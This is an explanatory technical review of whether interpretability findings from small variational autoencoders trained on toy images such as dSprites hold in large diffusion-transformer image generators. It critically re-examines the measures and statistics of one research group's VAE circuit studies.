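# Whether interpretability findings from small VAEs on toy images hold in large generative models

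## Small VAEs, large generators and causal interventions

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers, each with some uncertainty attached, and decodes that list back into the image. A VAE can work with only a few hundred thousand parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it convenient for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output. Researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on later parts of the network or its output. In small VAEs trained on simple rendered images, they have reported circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together carry out one function. They have also drawn graphs that link individual numbers in the encoded list to properties such as an object's shape or position.

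Image generators in everyday use have billions of parameters, learn from captioned photographs and artwork, and produce images by a different procedure. It is an open question whether a finding about a half-million-parameter model of white shapes on a black background also holds in these generators.

### How a VAE works

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each latent dimension, which is one number in the image's code $z$. The model draws each number from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Because the same image gets a different code on each draw, the decoder has to produce similar images from neighbouring codes. As a result, sliding one latent dimension up or down usually changes the picture smoothly.

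Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) used a typical small VAE in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, shrink a 64×64 image to an 8×8 grid with 128 channels. Another layer converts those 8,192 values into the means and variances of ten latent dimensions. The decoder roughly reverses these steps. Ten dimensions and 64×64 images were already standard when Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 such models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

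Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to lower a single quantity, averaged over all images:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, where $q(z|x)$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for image $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true pixels given a code $z$. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. In the prior, each latent dimension independently follows a standard normal distribution. Locatello and colleagues reverse the sign of the objective and maximise it.

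For a bell-curve encoder the KL term is a sum over latent dimensions, and each dimension contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, in which case the decoder receives pure noise from that dimension. A dimension that encodes something precisely adds more to the loss. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, it adds about 3.8. The weight β multiplies this contribution. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. At β = 4, the value in Roy and colleagues' experiments, the same encoding adds about 15, so training preserves it only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that. Models with β above 1 are called β-VAEs. As β rises, some dimensions tend to stop carrying information, and researchers hope that each remaining dimension will specialise in one property of the image.

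Other VAE variants use different penalties to encourage disentanglement. FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE penalise statistical dependence between the latent dimensions, and DIP-VAE-II penalises their covariance. VQ-VAE instead replaces the continuous code with entries from a codebook.

### Factors, disentanglement and DCI

A factor of variation is a property that differs between images, such as the shape, scale or position of an object. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent dimension encodes a single factor. For example, changing one dimension in a well-disentangled VAE would move the object sideways without resizing it, while changing one in an entangled VAE might shift, enlarge and slightly rotate the object.

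Researchers have proposed several scores for this, and Locatello and colleagues note that no single definition has won general acceptance. The one that matters most for the VAE studies comes from the DCI framework of Eastwood and Williams, whose initials stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. "DCI" below means the disentanglement score alone. In Locatello and colleagues' version, the calculation starts from 10,000 images whose factors are known. For each factor, a set of decision trees learns to predict the factor's value from the latent dimensions, and the trained trees show how much each dimension contributed to the prediction. That gives a table of importances $R_{ji}$ for factor $j$ and dimension $i$. The score is then

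$$\mathrm{DCI} = \sum_i \rho_i \,(1 - H_i).$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of dimension $i$'s importances across the factors, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. The weight $\rho_i$ is that dimension's share of the total importance in the table. With five factors, a dimension that helps to predict only horizontal position has entropy 0 and scores 1. A dimension that is equally important for horizontal position and scale scores about 0.57, and one that is equally important for all five factors scores 0.

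The DCI disentanglement score does not penalise a factor for being encoded in several dimensions, although the completeness score does. Three dimensions that all encode only horizontal position would each score a perfect 1. The calculation also never runs the decoder, so a high score shows that someone could read the factors from the code, but not that the decoder uses the code in that way.

### dSprites and photographs

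Much of this work uses dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 binary images of 64×64 pixels, each showing one white shape on a black background. Five factors completely determine each image: shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (six values), orientation (forty), horizontal position (thirty-two) and vertical position (thirty-two). The dataset contains every combination exactly once, so knowing that an image shows a heart gives no information about the heart's position or size. For any image and any factor, the dataset also contains another image that differs only in that factor.

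Photographs don't come with a full set of independent, labelled factors, or with matched pairs that differ in only one factor. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is one of the five datasets Roy and colleagues used. It has labels for facial attributes, and they used ten of these. The attributes are correlated; for example, most people with a beard are men. Lighting, pose, background and expression also vary, and a few yes-or-no labels capture little of that variation. The dataset also has no pairs of portraits that show the same person in the same light with only the hair colour changed. A researcher who wants such a pair has to edit a portrait, and the edit may alter other things too.

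VAE researchers have openly acknowledged that their settings are simple. Locatello and colleagues describe their own as a "toy scenario", with a few independent, uniformly distributed factors and no confounding variables. The term "toy image data" reflects the same simplicity, since it refers to rendered images with known and usually independent factors.

### Following a heart through the network

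An intervention means setting an input, a latent value or an internal activation by hand and measuring what changes downstream. An activation is the value a network component outputs for a given input. Roy and colleagues describe four kinds of intervention, which can all be explained with two dSprites images, one of a heart near the left edge and one of the same heart a few pixels further right. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

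The simplest intervention changes the input. The researcher encodes the left-hand heart $x$ and its twin $\tilde{x}$ and subtracts the first code from the second, $\Delta z = E(\tilde{x}) - E(x)$, where $E$ is the encoder. If, for example, the third latent dimension rises from −1.0 to 0.2 and the other nine barely move, the third dimension responds to horizontal position. The researcher can also look at the early convolutional layers, where much the same filters respond to both hearts but at different places in the grid. The last step of the encoder turns position into the value of a single number.

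The next intervention starts from the code. The researcher keeps the code of the left-hand heart, sweeps the third dimension from −3 to +3, a range that covers nearly all of a standard bell curve, and decodes at each setting. If the heart slides across the picture, the decoder does use that dimension for position, which DCI could not establish. Roy and colleagues turn the result into a score, causal effect strength (CES):

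$$\mathrm{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\| D(z) - D(\tilde{z}_i) \|^2\,\right]$$

$D$ is the decoder and $\tilde{z}_i$ is the code with dimension $i$ moved to a set value. CES is the average change in the decoder's output, measured in squared pixel differences. It stops growing once the heart has moved by its own width, because moving it further changes no more pixels. Roy and colleagues point out that colour images give larger values than black-and-white ones. They also describe the move as a unit change in one place and as the range from −3 to +3 in another. CES is therefore safer for comparing models on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

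Activation patching tests components inside the layers. The researcher runs the network on both hearts and stores all the activations, then runs it on the left-hand heart again, replacing one component's activation with the one from the right-hand heart. If the reconstructed heart shifts to the right, that component helps to carry position. If the heart doesn't move, the component carries something else, or another component also carries position. This encoder is a single chain of layers, so patching a whole layer replaces everything that later layers receive and always moves the heart the full distance. The researcher can therefore locate the information only by patching part of a layer.

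Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a given component. Researchers had earlier used it to measure how much of a language model's gender bias passed through particular parts of the network. If changing the input moves the heart ten pixels in the output, the total effect is ten pixels. The mediated effect is how far the heart moves when only one component receives its new activations and everything else keeps the old ones. If it moves three pixels, that component mediates 30% of the effect. The percentages for different components need not add up to 100, since two components may have a large effect together even if neither has any effect alone.

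Suppose patching identifies a few channels in the encoder, the third latent dimension and a few channels in the decoder. Patching all of these together moves the heart, and patching everything else leaves it where it was. These components and the connections between them form a circuit for horizontal position. A causal graph shows the same finding as a diagram. One arrow runs from the factor "horizontal position" to the third latent dimension, based on the change of input. Another runs from that dimension to the heart's position in the output, based on the sweep. A graph of the whole model has arrows for all five factors, and the researcher has to decide how large an effect must be to warrant an arrow.

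Roy and colleagues also ask whether the circuits for different factors overlap. They record how every neuron in a layer responds to each change in the heart, such as moving, enlarging or rotating it, and then correlate the layer's responses for each pair of changes. Circuit modularity is one minus the average correlation. A layer scores low if moving and enlarging the heart excite the same neurons in the same proportions, and high if each change excites a separate group of neurons.

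### The parts of a large image generator

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual design of a current image generator. The system has three parts: an autoencoder that compresses images, a network that removes noise from compressed images, and a text encoder that supplies the user's request.

The autoencoder is also a VAE, but a very different one from the models above. It shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps sixteen values at every point of the smaller grid, so it encodes a 1,024-pixel-square image as about 260,000 numbers, compared with ten in a small VAE. It is designed to lose as little image information as possible. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says the successor model's VAE was trained with three losses. One encourages exact reconstruction, another encourages perceptual similarity, and the third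 aligns the code with semantic representations, which makes it easier for the denoising network to model. None of these losses encourages each latent dimension to represent a single factor.

The denoising network does the generating. In one common recipe, rectified flow, training takes the compressed image $z_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $t$, and gives the network the mixture

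$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

together with $t$ and the encoded caption. The network has to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from image to noise, and the loss is its squared error. To make a new picture the system starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches $t = 0$, where the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into pixels. The standard version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 such steps, and the same network runs at every one. An intervention on this kind of model therefore has to specify a step as well as a component.

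In current systems the denoising network is usually a diffusion transformer (DiT), a transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained to turn noise into an image over many denoising steps. A DiT cuts the compressed image into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers in which every token can draw information from every other. Qwen-Image's DiT has 60 layers, which process the text alongside the image. Its text encoder is a separate, existing language model that can also read images, and the Qwen team left it unchanged during training.

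*FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs' launch post for a rival family of models, describes the same three parts: a retrained VAE, a rectified flow transformer and a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model. Not all generators use this design. HiDream-O1-Image, a 2026 generator, seems to work without the compression step, since the title of its technical paper, as listed in the references of *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), includes the phrase "pixel-level unified transformer".

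Interpretability researchers who study models of this size often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that is absent from the small-VAE work. It takes a vector of activations $a$ from one layer of a trained model, computes a much longer vector $f$ whose entries, called features, are nearly all zero, and reconstructs $a$ from $f$. In a common version, training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$, where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours zeros in $f$. A researcher can then increase or decrease one feature, put the altered activations back into the model and see how the image changes. Despite its name, an SAE is not a kind of VAE. Its inputs are activations rather than images, and the generator does not depend on it unless someone inserts it.

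The table gives the model sizes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for the openly downloadable member of the FLUX.2 family, lists all 32 billion parameters as part of the transformer. The most recent entry comes from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a release announcement that gives one size for the model.

| Model | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small VAE with ten latent dimensions | About 500,000 in the whole model (2.1 million for FactorVAE, including an auxiliary network used in training) | Roy and colleagues |
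| Qwen-Image, August 2025 | 20 billion in the denoising transformer, 7 billion in the text encoder, 127 million in the autoencoder | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
| FLUX.2 [dev], November 2025 | 32 billion in the denoising transformer, 24 billion in the text encoder | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, October 2026 | 5.6 billion | Black Forest Labs |

The newest open models are not the largest. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters in its image-generating part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Still, the smallest generator in the table has about 11,000 times as many parameters as the small VAEs, and the autoencoder inside Qwen-Image, a minor component of that model, has about 250 times as many.

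### Four changes at once

The two settings differ in four ways, including size. If researchers find a circuit in a small VAE but not in FLUX.2, any one or more of these differences could be the reason.

The data change from a complete grid of five independent factors to material that nobody has fully described. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Image on billions of image-text pairs. About 55% are in a broad "Nature" category, which also includes objects, interiors and food, and much of the rest is posters, slides, artwork and people. Roy and colleagues varied the data while leaving the other three almost unchanged, by training the same small VAE on photographs from CelebA.

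Model size affects which experiments are practical as well as what the model can represent. Roy and colleagues trained ninety models in about 18 hours of GPU time, so they could repeat every experiment with three random seeds. Researchers don't retrain a 32-billion-parameter generator three times to check whether the same circuit reappears. In principle, they could isolate the effect of size by widening a VAE while keeping its data and objective the same.

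A small VAE is a short chain of convolutional layers with a ten-number bottleneck, whereas a diffusion transformer (DiT) is a deep network that runs dozens of times per image. All the information the VAE's decoder receives passes through those ten numbers, which makes them an obvious place to intervene. A DiT has no comparable bottleneck. Each of its layers also adds its output to a running total, so information can bypass any one layer, and patching a single layer's output doesn't carry the whole effect as it does in a chain.

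The training objective is the easiest of the four to overlook, because both settings contain something called a VAE. A β-VAE's loss penalizes all information in its code, measured by how far the code departs from a prior with independent dimensions. Its designers chose this penalty hoping to get one factor per dimension. The denoising loss of a large generator rewards correct predictions and has no term for how the network organizes information internally. If single components of such a network match single factors, something other than a β-VAE-style penalty must be the cause.

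## What was found inside small VAEs

The circuits and causal graphs come largely from one research group. Dip Roy's May 2025 preprint, *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, covered three types of VAE. He and three co-authors then extended the work to six types and five datasets, with ninety trained models in total. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) later changed several of the measures and applied them to new models in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*.

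Most of the first study's findings about the networks' internals changed in the extended study. Some of the reversals probably come from the measures rather than the models, and several published figures don't match their formulas.

### The design of the studies

In the first study, Roy compared a standard VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE, trained on dSprites and on a synthetic dataset with known causal relationships. The factors in dSprites are independent, so a graph recovered from it can only link latent dimensions to factors. With the synthetic dataset, the researcher can compare the recovered graph with the true one.

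The extended study added β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE. It used dSprites, the CelebA portraits and three more datasets: 3DShapes (coloured renderings with six factors), MPI3D (more realistic images with seven factors) and SmallNORB (24,300 greyscale images of objects in varying light and from different angles). Roy and colleagues used three random seeds for each combination and trained every model for thirty passes through its data.

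The models use the same convolutional encoder and decoder, except that VQ-VAE adds a codebook and FactorVAE adds an auxiliary network. Roy and colleagues also kept the strength of each penalty the same on every dataset, setting β to 4 and γ, the weight on FactorVAE's penalty, to 10. They accepted that tuning these values might have improved disentanglement, because they wanted any difference between models to come from the type of penalty. This is a reasonable way to compare types, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a given type can form clean circuits, since a poorly chosen weight may leave a penalty with almost no effect.

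### Four measures

The published definition of causal effect strength (CES) is ambiguous. The formula sums the squared pixel differences, but Roy and colleagues also describe CES as a Euclidean norm, which is the square root of that sum. A standard VAE scores about 8.2 on dSprites, which would amount to about eight pixels flipping from black to white if CES is the sum of squares, or about 68 if it is the norm.

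Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is within the picture. If $p_{ik}$ is pixel $k$'s share of the total change when dimension $i$ moves, specificity is the inverse of the entropy of those shares:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{-\sum_k p_{ik} \log p_{ik}}$$

With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 190 pixels has a specificity of about 0.19, which is roughly what the standard VAE and FactorVAE score on dSprites. A change spread evenly over all 4,096 pixels scores 0.12. Despite its name, specificity does not involve factors, so a dimension that moves, enlarges and rotates a heart at the same time can still score well if the heart is small.

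The formula for circuit modularity uses $r_j$, a list of how strongly each unit in a layer responds when factor $j$ changes, and $K$, the number of factors:

$$M = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{corr}(r_j, r_k)$$

Suppose each factor moves only one of ten latent dimensions, all by the same amount, and no two factors move the same dimension. The correlation between any two factors' lists is then −0.11, so modularity is slightly above 1 (or 0.89 if the calculation ignores the sign of the correlation). If every factor moves the same dimensions in the same proportions, modularity is 0.

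The polysemanticity score is meant to measure how many factors a unit (a neuron, channel or latent dimension) responds to. A monosemantic unit responds to only one factor, and a polysemantic unit to several. Roy describes the score as higher for polysemantic units, but the formula in the first study does the opposite, giving 1 when a unit responds equally to all $K$ factors and $K$ when it responds to only one.

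A standard measure that would fit the description is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k r_k\right)^2}{\sum_k r_k^2},$$

where $r_k$ is the size of the unit's response to factor $k$. This equals 1 for a unit with a single response and $K$ for a unit with equal responses. Neither formula can produce a value below 1, yet the first study includes a score of 0.493. Roy's code must have computed something other than the published formula, so it is unclear which units he counted as monosemantic.

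### Circuits and graphs in the first study

Roy concluded that his interventions had isolated working circuits. Individual channels in the convolutional layers seemed to respond to particular factors, and modularity in those layers was 1.000, the value for responses with no average correlation. He drew a graph linking latent dimensions to factors and classed between 27% and 59% of units as monosemantic. FactorVAE did best on the first study's two main measures, with a disentanglement score of 0.084 and a mean CES of 4.59. The standard VAE scored 0.064 and 3.99, and β-VAE scored 0.051 and 3.43.

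The disentanglement scores are all very low. On a dataset with five factors, a dimension that is equally important for $5^{1-s}$ of them would get a DCI score of $s$. If the best model's score of 0.084 is a DCI score on dSprites, it corresponds to about 4.4 of the five factors, so even that model's latent dimensions mixed nearly all of them. A researcher can still draw an arrow from each dimension to the factor it is most strongly related to, but many of the omitted arrows would be almost as strong.

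The circuits also need more evidence than these measures provide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching the proposed components restores the behaviour, disabling them destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

In the extended study's "ablation study", Roy and colleagues removed parts of their analysis rather than parts of the network. Without the latent sweeps, for example, they could not compute CES. Leaving out activation patching changed none of their four summary scores, because none is calculated from patching results. The scores therefore can't show that a particular set of channels is necessary or sufficient for a factor such as horizontal position. They acknowledge that they have no summary measure for patching.

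### What changed between the versions

The table compares the three types of VAE that appear in all three papers. The figures for the extended study and the 2026 follow-up are for dSprites.

| Measure | Study | Standard VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | First | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | Extended | 0.100 | 0.305 | 0.104 |
| Mean CES | First | 3.99 | 3.43 | 4.59 |
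| Mean CES | Extended | 8.23 | 5.02 | 7.69 |
| Mean CES | Follow-up | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.156 |
| Latent-layer modularity | First | 0.051 | 0.438 | 0.274 |
| Latent-layer modularity | Extended | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Latent-layer modularity | Follow-up | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.126 |

β-VAE went from the least disentangled of the three to the most disentangled. Two other standard scores in the extended study also put it first on dSprites. One is the mutual information gap, which measures how much more the best latent dimension reveals about a factor than the second-best does. β-VAE scored 0.118 on it, compared with 0.015 for FactorVAE and 0.005 for the standard VAE. Still, a DCI score of 0.305 is what a dimension would get if it were equally important for about three of the five factors, so β-VAE was a long way from one factor per dimension.

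Modularity in the latent layer (the "mu" layer, where the encoder outputs the mean of each latent dimension) changed in the opposite direction. β-VAE had the highest value in the first study and the lowest, 0.001, in the extended one. This low value is hard to reconcile with its DCI score of 0.305. If different dimensions are important for different factors, changing different factors should move different dimensions. But a modularity of 0.001 means that moving, enlarging and rotating a shape all affect the ten dimensions in nearly identical proportions, and β-VAE's DCI score is consistent with a lot of mixing but hardly with that much.

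Modularity in the convolutional layers fell from 1.000 to near zero, so the claim about factor-specific channels no longer held. Roy and colleagues now concluded that the convolutional layers extract features useful for all factors, and that the factors separate only in the last step of the encoder, where a linear layer turns those features into latent dimensions. This is plausible, since an edge detector is as useful for locating a heart shape as for measuring it. But the evidence for separation in the latent layer comes mainly from 3DShapes, and on dSprites modularity is low in that layer too.

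The share of monosemantic units rose from 27–59% to about 100%, in every type of VAE and on every dataset.

One result held throughout. β-VAE had a lower CES than the standard VAE in all three papers, despite the changes to the networks and the formula. In the extended study, Roy and colleagues also trained β-VAEs on dSprites with five values of β, and CES fell at every step:

| β | DCI | Mean CES |
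|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 8.115 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.033 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 4.759 |
| 8 | 0.384 | 3.673 |
| 16 | 0.573 | 3.067 |

They describe this as a trade-off between CES and DCI, in which the model stops using some latent dimensions and the rest specialise. Their KL measurements support part of this explanation, since some of the β-VAE's dimensions contribute almost nothing to the KL term while others still contribute a lot. However, they count a dimension as active if its CES exceeds 1, and by that standard all ten of the β-VAE's dimensions are still active on dSprites. The lowest CES they list for these dimensions is 1.06.

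CES can also fall simply because reconstructions get worse. A higher β tends to worsen them, and a decoder that produces a blurred average of many images changes its output less when a dimension moves. In the follow-up, Roy and colleagues found that models with larger reconstruction errors had lower CES, with a correlation of −0.886 over 75 models, most of them trained on tables. They argue that this does not undermine the finding, because the penalty weakens the dimensions by worsening reconstruction. Either way, a fall in CES alone does not show that the model has reorganised its code.

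In the sweep, DCI dips by 0.087 at β = 8, which is well within the variation between seeds. The sweep used one seed per setting, and at β = 4 DCI ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across three seeds, the highest of which appears in the table. Roy and colleagues interpret the dip as a struggle between keeping and discarding dimensions, but seed variation is enough to explain it.

### Settings and measures that changed

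Roy and colleagues reduced FactorVAE's γ from 40 to 10 because training had become unstable with batches of 512 images. Their own check suggests that this change isn't why FactorVAE lost first place. On dSprites, DCI stayed between 0.130 and 0.138 and CES hardly changed across γ values of 10, 20, 40 and 80. They suspect that the auxiliary network, which estimates how strongly the latent dimensions depend on one another, stops providing a useful training signal early on. If so, these FactorVAEs were in effect standard VAEs, which would fit the two models' nearly equal DCI scores of 0.104 and 0.100. The check doesn't cover smaller batches, which might have given a different result.

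In the first study, Roy based the polysemanticity score on how much a unit's activation changed when a factor changed. In the extended study, the score instead depends on how a dimension's CES is distributed across the factors. Roy and colleagues attribute the jump to 100% monosemantic units to this difference, and suggest that CES is the better basis because it measures an effect on the output.

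This explanation has a problem. A researcher computes CES by moving a latent dimension and measuring the change in the picture, without using any factor, so a dimension should have about the same CES for every factor. Roy and colleagues make a closely related point in the follow-up, where they prove that CES does not depend on how one groups the input features. The formula from the first study gives exactly 1 for equal responses, and the extended study's scores are all about 1.000. If Roy and colleagues kept that formula, their result shows no selectivity, the opposite of what they concluded. A DCI score of 0.10 also rules out a code in which every dimension depends on a single factor.

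For the 2026 follow-up, Roy and colleagues redefined modularity. They first build a table of how strongly each latent dimension responds to each group of input features. For each dimension $d$, they then take the entropy $H_d$ of its responses over the $G$ groups:

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{H_d}{\log G}$$

$D$ is the number of latent dimensions. This is close to the DCI formula, except that every dimension counts equally, however weakly it responds.

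The interventions behind the new score also differ. For dSprites, Roy and colleagues assigned each pixel to the factor that affects it most, then altered all the pixels in a group together. Brightening the pixels assigned to "horizontal position" produces a picture unlike anything in the dataset, rather than moving the heart sideways. The follow-up's modularity values are therefore not a third measurement of the quantity in the earlier papers, despite the shared name.

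As a baseline in the follow-up, Roy and colleagues recomputed modularity after assigning features to groups at random. Across all 75 models, the average fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so random groups produced about four fifths of the original score. They also compared the types of VAE in pairs. Modularity did not distinguish any two types after correction for the number of tests, whereas CES distinguished nine of the ten pairs.

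### Checking the statistics

In the first study, Roy reported a correlation of 0.94 between disentanglement and the product of modularity and CES, which would link the internal measures to an established score, but the three published rows do not produce that correlation. Using latent-layer modularity, the product is 0.20 for the standard VAE, with a disentanglement score of 0.064; 1.50 for β-VAE, with a score of 0.051; and 1.26 for FactorVAE, with a score of 0.084. The correlation between these products and scores is about −0.06. Even a correlation of 0.94 would be weak evidence with only three points, since unrelated data would give one at least that strong more than a fifth of the time.

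The six types of VAE in the extended study are really five. β-TC-VAE divides the average KL term into three parts and gives each its own weight:

$$w_1\, I(x;z) + w_2\, \mathrm{TC}(z) + w_3 \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

The first part is the information the code carries about the image. The second, total correlation (TC), is the statistical dependence between the latent dimensions. The third measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior. With all three weights at 1, the parts add up to the ordinary KL term, so the objective is that of a standard VAE. Roy and colleagues used those weights, then raised the weight on total correlation to 6 for the follow-up.

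The duplicate is a useful control because both sets of models have the same objective. On dSprites they have almost the same CES (8.231 and 8.234) and similar DCI scores (0.100 and 0.090). Their latent-layer modularity is 0.132 and 0.090, so models with the same objective can differ by 0.04. That difference is larger than the gap between β-VAE and FactorVAE in the extended study.

β-VAE's lead in disentanglement is less certain than the extended study suggests. Roy and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.062 to 0.138 for the standard VAE's DCI score and 0.176 to 0.434 for β-VAE's, and call the difference statistically significant because the intervals don't overlap. The β-VAE interval is only one standard deviation either side of the mean, while the other interval uses two. The three β-VAE scores must be about 0.157, 0.287 and 0.471, given the published range and mean. A conventional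 95% interval for three such values runs from below zero to about 0.70, which includes the standard VAE's score.

The β-VAEs' lead may still be real. The three standard VAEs had a mean score of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.019, so none of them can have scored above about 0.13, which means every β-VAE beat every standard VAE. If the two types were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. Three seeds are enough to suggest which type does better on dSprites, but not by how much.

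CES and DCI trade off on dSprites, with a correlation of −0.95 across the averages of five types of VAE. The figure is correct, but it depends heavily on β-VAE. The correlation for the other four types is about −0.42, and two of those have the same objective. The sweep over β is better evidence because it changes one setting at a time, and the comparison between types adds little to it.

The causal mediation results don't show where the network processes shape. For shape, Roy and colleagues report mediation strengths of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 in the encoder's three convolutional layers. The strengths for the other factors differ from these by less than 0.01. They infer that the first two layers do most of the processing. But everything the latent layer receives passes through the third convolutional layer. If mediation strength were the share of the effect passing through a layer, it would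 be 100% for all three. The follow-up's ratios are close to 100% for every layer. Another table in the extended study lists mediation values of about 588 for dSprites, so the paper must use the term for more than one quantity. The uniform values across factors may still mean that the convolutional layers treat all factors alike.

### Sweeping a dimension too far

The fixed sweep from −3 to +3 in the earlier studies makes sense only if the latent dimension takes such values. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the main risks of activation patching that it can create internal states the network would not normally produce. Sweeps carry the same risk. If a decoder has never received a value of 3 from some dimension, its output at 3 shows little about how it uses that dimension on real images.

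In the follow-up, Roy and colleagues correct for this by sweeping each dimension over three of its own standard deviations on either side of its mean. They call this standard deviation the effective spread and define it as either the variation in the dimension's mean between images or the encoder's typical uncertainty about a single image, whichever is larger.

Sweeping a latent dimension over a fixed range can overstate its effect on real images. Suppose a dimension has an effective spread of 0.1 and the decoder is roughly linear, so that moving the dimension by one unit changes the output by an amount $J$. In an evenly spaced sweep from −3 to +3, the average distance from the centre is 1.5, so the output changes by $1.5J$ on average. On real images, the dimension stays almost entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. An evenly spaced sweep over that range changes the output by $0.15J$ on average,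 so the fixed sweep overstates the effect tenfold.

In general, the fixed sweep overstates the effect by a factor of one divided by the effective spread. If CES squares the differences, the factor in this example is 100. At the ends of the sweep, the dimension is 30 standard deviations from its mean; the follow-up incorrectly gives 300.

This arithmetic is sound, but a spread of 0.1 should be unusual in a trained VAE. Roy and colleagues call it common under a strong KL penalty, but the penalty favours a larger spread. By the KL formula, a dimension whose means vary between images by 0.1 and whose uncertainty is also 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the loss at β = 1. If the encoder multiplied the dimension by seven and the decoder divided it by seven, the code would carry the same information but add only about 0.35. Training favours that change, especially at higher β.

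The penalty is lowest when the squares of the two numbers add up to 1, which makes the larger number at least 0.71. For a dimension at this optimum, the fixed sweep therefore overstates the effect by a factor of at most 1.4. This limit also applies to dimensions the model no longer uses, because their uncertainty goes to 1.

The published results don't show a large distortion either. According to Roy and colleagues, the fixed sweep could hide the weakening of β-VAE's dimensions. If it did, correcting the sweep should have widened the gap between β-VAE and the standard VAE. β-VAE's CES on dSprites was 39% lower than the standard VAE's in the extended study, but only 21% lower in the follow-up, which used the corrected sweep. However, the follow-up also used fully connected networks, trained them for up to 200 passes through the data, and measured absolute rather than squared differences. Separating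 the effect of the new sweep from those changes would require running both sweeps on the same models.

The dSprites figures in the follow-up need checking too. Roy and colleagues say they left the pixels as zeros and ones, and report a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.246 for the standard VAE. A uniform mid-grey image would score 0.25. Either they rescaled the pixels, or the models had barely learned to reconstruct the shapes. Until it is clear which, the follow-up's CES values are weak evidence of how much a real dSprites model changes its output.

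### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have replicated the first study or the extended one. Sciety, a site that collects public evaluations of preprints, shows no reviews or discussion of the first study.

Other researchers had already intervened on the latent dimensions of VAEs. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, a 2022 conference paper, describes a method that relies on a VAE's tendency to pull slightly altered codes back towards familiar ones. The researchers used it to separate informative changes in the code from noise and to measure how latent dimensions depend on one another. They also proposed a disentanglement score that accounts for the decoder's behaviour, because existing scores may rely on spurious correlations. Their work supports latent interventions as a method but does not test Roy's claims about channels or modularity.

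A replication would be cheap, because the models are small and Roy and colleagues have released the code for the extended study.

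## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Researchers hold roughly three views on whether larger models trained on photographs contain structure similar to that reported in small VAEs. A replication would test whether the small VAEs contain that structure, but it would not settle this disagreement. On the general-mechanism view, small models show mechanisms that many networks share. On the toy-setting view, the tidy structure comes from independent factors and a narrow bottleneck, and should disappear without them. On the model-by-model view, the methods carry over, but researchers have to establish the findings again for each model.

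Most of this debate is about image classifiers and language models, and few participants mention VAEs. Applying their arguments to VAEs is therefore an extrapolation, and it is more justified for some arguments than for others.

### General mechanisms

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) make the best-known case for shared mechanisms in their essay *Zoom In*. They claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and call this universality. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons that responds to some property of the input.

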